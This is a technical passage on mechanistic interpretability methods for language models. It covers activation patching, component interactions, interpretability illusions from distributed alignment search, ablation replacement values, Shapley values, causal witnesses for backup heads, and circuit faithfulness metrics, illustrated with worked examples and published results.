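The effects in the last three networks do not add up. Their cross-interactions are −4, +1 and +2, and come entirely from the two states that never occur. But off-distribution states do not always produce interactions. The first network passes through the same two states, and its effects add up exactly.

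Interactions can also arise between natural states. Suppose instead that A marks a question and B marks the past tense, and that a later neuron fires only for questions in the past tense. All four combinations occur in ordinary text, so the interaction describes something the model computes. The value of xINT does not distinguish this case from an interaction that involves activations the model never produces on its own. However, unnatural activations and large interactions often occur together, because the curvature bound grows with the size of the changes, so interventions that move activations further allow larger interactions.

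### A direction that matters only when patched

A patch can target a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. The researcher replaces only the activation's coordinate along that direction with the coordinate from another prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch changes the answer as if some property of the prompt had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find such a direction even in a component that plays no part in the behaviour.

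Their simplest example is a linear network that maps a number x to three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ along this direction only because the first unit differs, but the patch adds 2 to both units, changing the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x were 5, although the third unit still holds 1.

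Patching the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect disappears when the researcher patches more. This happens because patching along the perpendicular direction, the first unit minus the second, lowers the output by 4, which cancels the rise of 4. The network is linear, so there is no interaction. Effects can therefore add up perfectly and still mislead a researcher about which units the network uses.

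Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They ran DAS on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect its output.

| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Predictions that flipped |
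|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, but the residual stream direction does not. Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation, that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other. They thought this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They expect directions with this kind of effect in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the layer plays no part in that communication.

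They also found misleading directions in GPT-2 XL that, when patched, changed its answers to factual prompts, such as which city a landmark is in. Patching one of these directions is nearly equivalent to making a small edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers were able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry will be common. They objected to calling it an illusion because they saw it as a fact about how networks represent information, and they considered the evidence from real models weak.

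They argue in part that the test can reject a correct explanation. When they applied it to the third unit of the linear network, which does carry x, removing the disconnected part of its direction left only 20% of the effect. But this figure depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the remaining part has the full effect when rescaled to that length. So does the remaining part of the misleading direction, because only one combination of the three units affects the output. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP's activation space affect its output.

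Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a fall of 46.7% is substantial because three such components together would change the answer, but this assumes that the three effects add up. For factual recall, each direction came from a single pair of facts, so it may have encoded nothing more general than the answer to insert.

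Neither objection shows that the MLP is part of the ordinary IOI mechanism. Patching the whole layer hardly changes the output, which is fairly good evidence that the layer does not normally supply the position signal. The direction can still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests how far three common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, the second replaces an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, and the third is Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions to patch.

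Grant and colleagues plotted natural and altered activations along the two directions of greatest variance and measured how far the intervention moved each activation. They also calculated the earth mover's distance, which is how far one distribution's probability mass has to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. The researchers stress that this does not invalidate the methods.

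They also prove that exchanging coordinates between natural activations must eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, if they fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

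Divergence is harmless if it does not affect later computation. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a value that is 1 on short prompts and 3 on long ones. Patching the 1 into a long prompt creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. The distinction depends on the researcher's claim, because activating such a pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but not necessarily a claim that a direction can control the output.

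In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. Adding the mean difference between the classes moves two class B inputs into class A, one of them through a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural class A input. To confirm that divergence caused this change, they move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, and the effect disappears. This check isn't conclusive, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class A states. That average scores exactly 0, so it falls short of class A, even though the two states score 0.25 and 0.5. The same check would also remove the effect for the other patched input, which reached class A without the inactive unit.

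A patch can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts, so testing it in just one can miss it. In an extended version of the network, activating the silent unit brings a third class closer to its threshold. The network still assigns the patched input to class A in most contexts, but a context signal too weak to change the result in any ordinary run now makes it choose the third class.

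Their remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. Suppose a patch should produce an activation with certain values of the underlying variables. They average natural activations that already have those values, call the average h_CL, and penalise the distance between it and the patched activation ĥ:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model based on Llama, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. On synthetic data, a version of the penalty restricted to the relevant directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used to train them.

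The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty also requires natural examples of the intended state. In the singular and plural example, no natural activation has both features on, so a researcher who wanted to turn on B without turning off A would have no natural examples to average.

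### Detectors and planted pathways

Nobody knows which patches in an ordinary language model succeed for the wrong reason, so researchers can't check whether a detector identifies them correctly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where this was known by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

1. They choose a direction in the input to an MLP layer after the patch and find the highest value it reaches on any benchmark prompt.
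2. They add a unit that fires only slightly above that value, so it is silent on every benchmark prompt and the model's behaviour does not change. Each model gets 24 such units.
3. They let the units influence the output, either directly or through existing neurons.
4. They run each intervention with the planted units on and off. If it produces the intended answer only when they are on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

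They tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for a noun such as "king". In three families of planted pathways, at least one unit or neuron leaves its natural range. In the fourth, the in-range family, the effect is spread over 128 neurons. Each of these stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

The table shows how well the detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The values are ROC-AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5, and each range covers all the models and both tasks.

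| Detector | Some value out of range | Only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| moving later layers to nearby natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

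The first two detectors measure how unusual the patched activation is at the site of the patch. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. On the gender task, wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

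After the patch, the last two detectors force later neurons back into the states found in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. Their high scores in the first column are partly circular, because clamping a planted unit to its natural value of zero switches it off, and Liu and Chen define the correct label in nearly the same way. The second column is therefore a fairer test. No detector was reliable there for every model, and clamping scored only 0.39 for Qwen on the gender task.

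These results cast doubt on a rule used by *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The library flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance and labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. But an important component can have a large effect for legitimate reasons, and the distance does not reliably identify patches that act through the wrong mechanism.

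Methods that search for effective patches are especially likely to exploit hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on them. The share was only 0.2% to 7% for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, perhaps because the model's own signal is stronger there. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the gender task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes used planted pathways despite the penalty.

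In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS patches depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen on subject-verb agreement, where 49 of 154 successes did so when the method excluded only the ordinary DAS direction and one main direction of variation. The low rates for standard methods suggest that their successes rarely rely heavily on individual neurons leaving their natural range. But the measurement detected at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes in the in-range family, so it provides almost no evidence about unnatural combinations. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final token and misses any hidden pathway through attention.

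### Choosing a replacement value

Different ablation methods can therefore fail for different reasons. Suppose a component's value M is 1 on half of all prompts and 3 on the other half. One later unit outputs M itself, and another outputs (M − 2)², which is 1 on every natural prompt. The table gives the average squared error that each method causes in each unit.

| Replacement | Error in M | Error in (M − 2)² |
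|---|---|---|
| zero | 5 | 9 |
| mean (2) | 1 | 1 |
| resampled (1 or 3 at random) | 2 | 0 |
| best constant for each unit | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation is based on the assumption that a zero activation carries no information for later layers. Here zero is outside the range the model naturally produces, so both errors are large.

Mean ablation relies on the average being a neutral value. It minimises the error in the first unit, but the second unit receives a value of 2, which never occurs naturally and changes that unit's output. A researcher might conclude that the second unit depends on the information in M, even though its output is the same on every natural prompt.

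Resample ablation assumes that any natural value is acceptable in any context. It leaves the second unit undisturbed, but gives the first unit the wrong value half the time. This gives later computation false information instead of only removing information, and the error is twice that of mean ablation.

Li and Janson (2024) call this extra damage spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Their method replaces the activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so they attribute any loss that resampling adds beyond this to spoofing rather than missing information. In the example, the best constant is 2 for the first unit and either 1 or 3 for the second. If the model uses both units, no constant is ideal for both, and the choice depends on how much each unit contributes to the loss.

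No formula gives the best constant for a real model, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean on the task and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples stops improving. The definition assumes that the least harmful constant is the best stand-in for missing information. It does not require the constant to stay within the natural range, and it allows the constant to compensate for an unrelated weakness in the model.

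Noising with a matched corrupted prompt is milder than resampling from an arbitrary prompt, because the inserted activation is mostly the same as the one it replaces. An older causal tracing method corrupts the run by adding random noise to the token embeddings, so the whole run starts from an unnatural state. The results are also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original study used.

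### Ablating many components at once

When a faithfulness test ablates everything outside a circuit, small departures from the natural distribution in each component can add up to a large one.

Suppose the 144 heads of GPT-2 small contributed independently and equally to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, each with a variance of 1. Natural activations would lie about 27.7 from their mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Mean-ablating one head would reduce the distance to 27.6, well within the normal range. Mean-ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit would reduce it to 11.8, more than 20 standard deviations below normal. In a real model the heads contribute unequally and depend on one another, so these figures only illustrate how individually harmless ablations can combine to produce abnormal activations.

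Under the same assumptions, resampling every head separately would cause no shift, because independent values can occur in any combination. Resampling does cause a shift when components depend on one another. Suppose a network has 10 independent pairs like the singular and plural features, and a researcher resamples one member of each pair from a random prompt. Each pair has a 50% chance of remaining in a natural state, so the chance that all 10 do is 1 in 1,024.

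Taking every value from the same prompt helps if the set includes whole groups of dependent components. Patching both members of all 10 pairs would reproduce that prompt's state exactly. Patching more components therefore does not always cause a larger shift. This may be one reason ablating all 144 heads harmed the IOI task less than ablating the 26 circuit heads, since the 144 inserted outputs all came from the same corrupted run and so were consistent with one another.

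Optimal ablation has a similar weakness when applied to many components. *MIB* calculates a constant for each component in advance and uses these constants to search for circuits. Each constant is chosen to do the least damage when the rest of the network is intact, but the constants may work badly together.

The shift can be larger still when the corrupted prompts vary everything the circuit depends on, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for confirming a circuit.

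Researchers could measure the problem directly by ablating more and more components and recording how far later activations move from their natural distribution. The main experiments by Grant and colleagues and by Liu and Chen intervene at one site at a time, so they don't measure this growth. Resampling many components also mostly produces states in which each value is natural but the combination is not, and Liu and Chen's detectors perform worst on these states. A poor faithfulness score could therefore mean that the circuit lacks an important component, or that the ablations together created a state the model never normally produces. Repeating the test with other replacement values can help distinguish these explanations, because a missing component should lower the score whichever values the researcher inserts.

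## Scoring components in sets rather than one at a time

The effects of interacting components don't add up even when a better replacement value makes the ablation more natural. With the readout min(3, A + B) from the earlier example, ablating A or B alone lowers the output by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 3. The right score for A depends on how the researcher wants to use it.

- To divide the joint effect fairly, A and B should get 1.5 each, because they play identical roles.
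- To predict the result of ablating any given set, the researcher needs 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for the pair.
- To describe who depends on whom, the researcher needs to know that A's effect rises from 1 to 2 once B is gone.

Assigning each component a share of 1.5 gives the right total for the pair but the wrong prediction for either component alone. The single effects are right for each component alone but add up to the wrong total. Predicting both cases accurately requires extra terms for groups of components, such as the pair terms that Ma and colleagues fitted to autoencoder latents.

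Measuring only effects on the output can also miss dependences between components, because B can depend on A and C on B without C depending on A. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A published circuit in the small language model Pythia-70M contained a feature for continuing sequences that seemed to have no inputs. Mueller traced what drives that feature's activation, rather than what drives the model's output, and found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

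### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For ablation, the researcher removes the components one after another in a random order and records how much further the output drops at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average drop over all possible orders. In symbols, with m components,

φₖ = (1/m!) Σ [v(P ∪ {k}) − v(P)]

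where v(S) is the joint effect of ablating the set S, the sum runs over all m! orders, and P is the set of components that come before k in each order.

Two components can be ablated in only two orders. For min(3, A + B), ablating A first lowers the output by 1, and ablating A after B lowers it by 2, so A's Shapley value is the average, 1.5.

| Readout | NIE of A | xINT(A, B) | Joint effect | Shapley value of A |
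|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| min(3, A + B) | 1 | +1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| max(0, A + B − 3) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| \|A − B\| | −2 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

B has the same value as A in every row, so the shares always add up to the joint effect. In these examples, A and B are the only things that differ between the prompts, and A's two drops are its noising and denoising effects. A's Shapley value is the average of these two drops.

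In the table, each Shapley value equals the component's NIE plus half of xINT. In larger sets, the value includes half of each pairwise interaction the component takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps only the individual and pairwise terms of this sum and uses them to decide which attention heads to prune, but it divides up the entropy of attention patterns rather than patching effects.

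Splitting an interaction between components also hides it. Two redundant components with shares of 1.5 look the same as two independent components that each have an effect of 1.5, though ablating one lowers the output by 1 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second. With |A − B|, both components get 0, as would a component with no connection to the output, even though ablating either one changes the output by 2. Redundancy also makes each share smaller. If ten heads each write 2 and the output caps their sum at 2, each head gets 0.2, so a researcher who keeps only the highest scores may discard the whole mechanism.

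It is also unclear whether the shares are fair when one component reads from another. In the linear chain from an earlier section, A writes 2 and B copies it, giving an output of 4. The Shapley values are 3 for A and 1 for B, even though each has a direct effect of 2.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, which is infeasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Sampling random orders takes 144 runs per order, so 1,000 orders take 144,000 runs for each prompt pair, compared with 144 for patching every head once. Many of those runs also ablate a large mixed set of heads, which can create the unnatural states described in the last section. The method is practical when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which have only eight subsets.

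### Checking for interactions without measuring them all

A researcher may only want to know whether interactions are large enough to worry about. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. Their check, which takes little compute, compares the effect of ablating a set of components together with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. If the two match, either there are no interactions or positive and negative ones cancel, as many do in the IOI circuit. Repeating the comparison on parts of the set would expose some of the cancellation.

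They also define the interaction itself, using averages over a dataset in place of one corrupted prompt. For a function f of two inputs that vary independently, the interaction at the values x₀ and y₀ is

f(x₀, y₀) − E f(x₀, Y) − E f(X, y₀) + E f(X, Y)

where E is the average over the inputs written as capitals. If each average contains only one corrupted value, this is xINT with its sign reversed. Their Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD) writes the output on one prompt as a sum of such terms of every order. The Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD) does the same for the average output over a dataset. Its second-order term is the average of f over pairs that occur together minus its average when X and Y come from different examples. If f multiplies its inputs, this is their covariance.

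The GCPD term can also reflect behaviour that natural inputs never trigger. For example, a readout might compute A − B − 4 max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B are the singular and plural features, exactly one of which is on in natural text. The output averages 0 on natural sentences that are half singular and half plural. When A and B come from different sentences, the four combinations give 1, −1, 0 and −4, which average −1. The term is therefore 1, entirely because of combinations that do not occur in text.

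### Preemption and pinned witnesses

Philosophers studied the problem of backup components long before researchers began ablating attention heads. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so the outcome doesn't depend on her throw. Philosophers call this preemption. If both rocks hit at the same time, they call it overdetermination, and the outcome depends on neither throw alone.

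Mueller classifies the backup name movers and the Hydra effect as preemption. He writes that single ablations would find the preempting component and miss only its backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, single ablations miss both. He also cautioned in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect often add up, so each has a measurable effect. He still objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then systematically miss those kinds.

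*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) takes its solution from the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event. To test a suspected cause, we can remove it while holding some other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. If we hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit the bottle, removing Billy's throw has no effect.

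In a network, the witnesses are components downstream of the patched ones that the researcher pins to their values from the starting run. They are unrelated to the "recanting witness", which is the term for the earlier residual stream. Suppose component A writes 2, and a backup component B writes whatever is needed to bring the total to 2. The clean output is 2, and ablating A leaves it at 2 because B then writes 2. With B pinned at its clean value of 0, ablating A lowers the output to 0, so A's effect is 2.

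Nobody knows beforehand which components to pin, and searching for the right ones takes a lot of computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives a procedure that finds every actual cause. Pruning helps in practice, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) instead averages over witness sets, and proves that under certain conditions every actual cause gets a score above zero. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues extend this average to sets of patched components, calling the result the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). Each draw divides the network into components to patch, components to pin and components that recompute as usual.

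On the IOI task, the name movers have a noising score of 0.14 without witnesses, and their backups have 0.74. With witnesses the order reverses: the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured in the intact model follow the same order as the scores with witnesses, because pinning everything downstream of a head leaves only its direct effect.

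Pinning everything downstream removes indirect effects, as path patching to the output does, and those effects can be part of the mechanism. The heads that detect a repeated name act mostly through later heads, so pinning the later heads should hide much of the earlier heads' importance.

The pinned state can be unnatural too. Suppose the network computes the plural feature B as 1 − A. Ablating A on a singular prompt then turns B on, which gives the natural state (A, B) = (0, 1). Pinning B at its clean value instead gives (0, 0), which no sentence produces. With the readout A − B + max(0, 1 − A − B), ordinary ablation of A lowers the output by 2, while ablation with B pinned leaves it unchanged. Pinning a backup head at its clean value while the name movers hold corrupted values creates a similarly unnatural state, because the model produces that clean value only when the name movers are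 working.

### Learning which sets to ablate

Estimating WISE takes many random sets for each head. JuntaLearner, the learning algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, instead searches for sets with large effects.

1. Give every head a trainable number, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and patch the k heads with the highest totals. Draw several sets this way.
3. Pin none, half or all of the heads downstream of each set, depending on the settings.
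4. Measure how much the logit difference falls on a batch of prompt pairs, and use the gradient to raise the numbers of heads that make the fall larger.
5. When the leading heads stop changing, or the steps for this size run out, continue with a smaller k.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training, rescaled at each step and clipped so that one lucky draw can't decide the order.

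For GPT-2 small, the set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets come first because some effects appear only when several heads are ablated together. If two heads matter only when both are ablated, ablating one head at a time never detects them, but a random set of 20 of the 144 heads contains both about 1.8% of the time. The smaller sets then separate the heads that cause the effect from those that happened to be in the same set.

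Step 4 measures the drops with exact patching, but the updates still rely on gradients. Unlike attribution patching, the method computes these gradients with a whole set of components already patched.

### Necessity and specificity

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues add a measure of necessity, called kill, because faithfulness does not show how much the intact model depends on a circuit. Kill is the drop from ablating the circuit divided by the drop from ablating every candidate component. They also account for specificity with a net score, which is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks.

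A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit with one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. The circuits shared most of their MLP layers. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* mostly avoids the specificity problem by using only attention heads. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone destroys performance on every task.

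The main comparison covers five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score below is a measure capped at 1 and averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. "Signed" rankings put the most helpful heads first, and the others order heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction.

| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
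|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| exact patching of single heads, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| integrated gradients, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

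JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods on kill, but with one setting per model it is hardly better than patching heads one at a time. Keeping the sign of the single scores made a much larger difference. The tuned row is biased upward because, for each entry, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the measure that entry reports.

The results are also weak evidence that witnesses help. All three single-setting versions pin nothing, so they score plain set ablations. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but lowered the other two. Training with shrinking sets did better on every model and measure than using single heads throughout training, but each of the nine estimated differences was smaller than its standard deviation.

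Speed is a clearer advantage on large models. Exact patching takes longer the more heads a model has, while JuntaLearner runs a fixed number of steps. On the slowest task with Llama, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes and exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching.

### Faithfulness curves and overshoot

A faithfulness curve shows how much of the behaviour circuits of increasing size retain. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define each point as

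faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit difference when only the named part keeps its clean activations. If effects were additive, a circuit's faithfulness would be its share of the sum of all single effects, and the best circuit of any size would contain the components with the highest signed scores. It would also make no difference whether a researcher removed the circuit or kept only the circuit, because kill would equal faithfulness.

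For a circuit C and the remaining components R, the decomposition of joint effects gives the gap exactly:

kill − faithfulness = −xINT(C, R) / (effect of ablating everything)

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, joint ablations of GPT-2 small give the IOI circuit a kill score of 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29 but a faithfulness of 1 − 1.44 / 3.68 = 0.61. If only one score were reported, the circuit would seem either more than complete (kill score) or missing a large part (faithfulness).

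Interactions also change the curve's shape. With min(3, A + B), keeping only A gives a faithfulness of 0.67. With max(0, A + B − 3), keeping only A gives 0, and adding B raises faithfulness to 1. A has a noising effect of 1 in both networks, so we can't predict the curve's shape from that score.

Some circuits outperform the whole model, which can happen even when components don't interact. If three components add 3, 1 and −2, the model's output is 2, and a circuit without the harmful component outputs 4, for a faithfulness of 2. Interactions can also raise or lower faithfulness, since ablating the components outside a circuit can change how much those inside contribute. One common measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve, which would be at most 1 if no circuit did better than the model. In Arad and colleagues' results, a method based on integrated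 gradients reached a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma-2-2B.

Whether such overshoot is good depends on the purpose, so *MIB* also uses the circuit-model distance (CMD). CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and it penalises overshoot as much as undershoot. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining how the model works, including its flaws.

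Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that overshoot at some circuit sizes can also make up for failure at others under CPR. Half of the area comes from circuits that contain between 50% and 100% of the components, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. The choice of summary can reverse a comparison. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3, one ranking in *Slaying the Hydra* recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while another stays at zero until circuits contain about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The later one scores higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) but lower on the capped logarithmic score (0.59 to 0.76).

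Arora and colleagues' own method, Matryoshka Attribution, also learns scores from sets, but in the opposite direction. At each training step it picks a random size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, moves the others towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. The objective keeps rewarding a higher logit difference even past the intact model's value. The method led *MIB*'s leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues attribute most of its CPR advantage to this overshoot. Summed over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution and 9.1 for JuntaLearner. But Matryoshka Attribution's curve also rose earlier than JuntaLearner's on average, so its advantage doesn't come only from overshoot.

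### Choosing a circuit from a ranked list

Most methods produce one ranked list and take the top k components as the circuit of size k. When components interact, there may be no list whose top k components are the best circuit for every k. Suppose A and B contribute 3 together but nothing separately, and C contributes 1 on its own. The best circuit of size one is C, and the best of size two is A with B. No list gives both, because the first requires C at the top and the second requires A and B in the top two places. JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution use sets in training, but both still return a ranked list. A greedy search, which Mueller suggests as a compromise, also fails here, because it picks C first, and then adding either A or B alone doesn't help.

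One team in the BlackboxNLP shared task changed the selection step instead. They discarded connections whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data, reserved a fixed proportion of the circuit for the largest positive scores, and replaced the greedy choice of connections with integer programming. Compared with the best integrated-gradients baseline, this raised CPR for IOI in Llama-3.1-8B from 2.08 to 2.39, but lowered it for Gemma-2-2B from 3.20 to 3.01. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, CMD was 0.45, against 0.13 for a baseline. The method still scores each connection separately, so better selection can't recover an effect that appears only when two connections change together.

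### Remove interactions or report them

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) treats interactions as a distortion that makes important components look unimportant. It uses Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Stopping either soldier alone would not have saved the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither caused his death.

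Attention heads can behave in the same way. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If a researcher suppresses the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The gradient fails too. If gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to the attention weight sⱼ, the slope with respect to the score aⱼ is

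∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

which is close to zero when every position with a substantial weight carries the same information.

The Gradient Interaction Modifications method changes backpropagation in three places. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights over more positions so that the differences no longer vanish. It holds the normalisation factor fixed to remove that source of self-repair. It also divides the gradient of a product by the number of factors. For example, if a query is 4X and a key is 5X, changing X from 3 to 0 lowers their product from 180 to 0, but the ordinary gradient estimates a drop of 360. Dividing by two, because the product has two factors, gives the correct drop of 180.

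This is a strong case for the correction when someone needs a ranking and can't practically test combinations. But a corrected score no longer predicts the effect of ablating one component, and neither does a score from the version of integrated gradients that moves every component at once. Edin and colleagues also chose the softmax correction by trial and error, based on how well it approximated joint ablations.

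*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues for reporting interactions. In the IOI circuit, the interaction distinguishes a name mover, whose importance the rest of the network masks, from a head that matters only because others use its output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compare this with a medical study in which drinking alcohol was linked to more *H. pylori* infection in younger people and less in older ones. An average effect that leaves out the interaction would be misleading for both groups. MacLeod and colleagues propose that an interaction never seen on well-tested inputs could be a warning that a model is doing something new.

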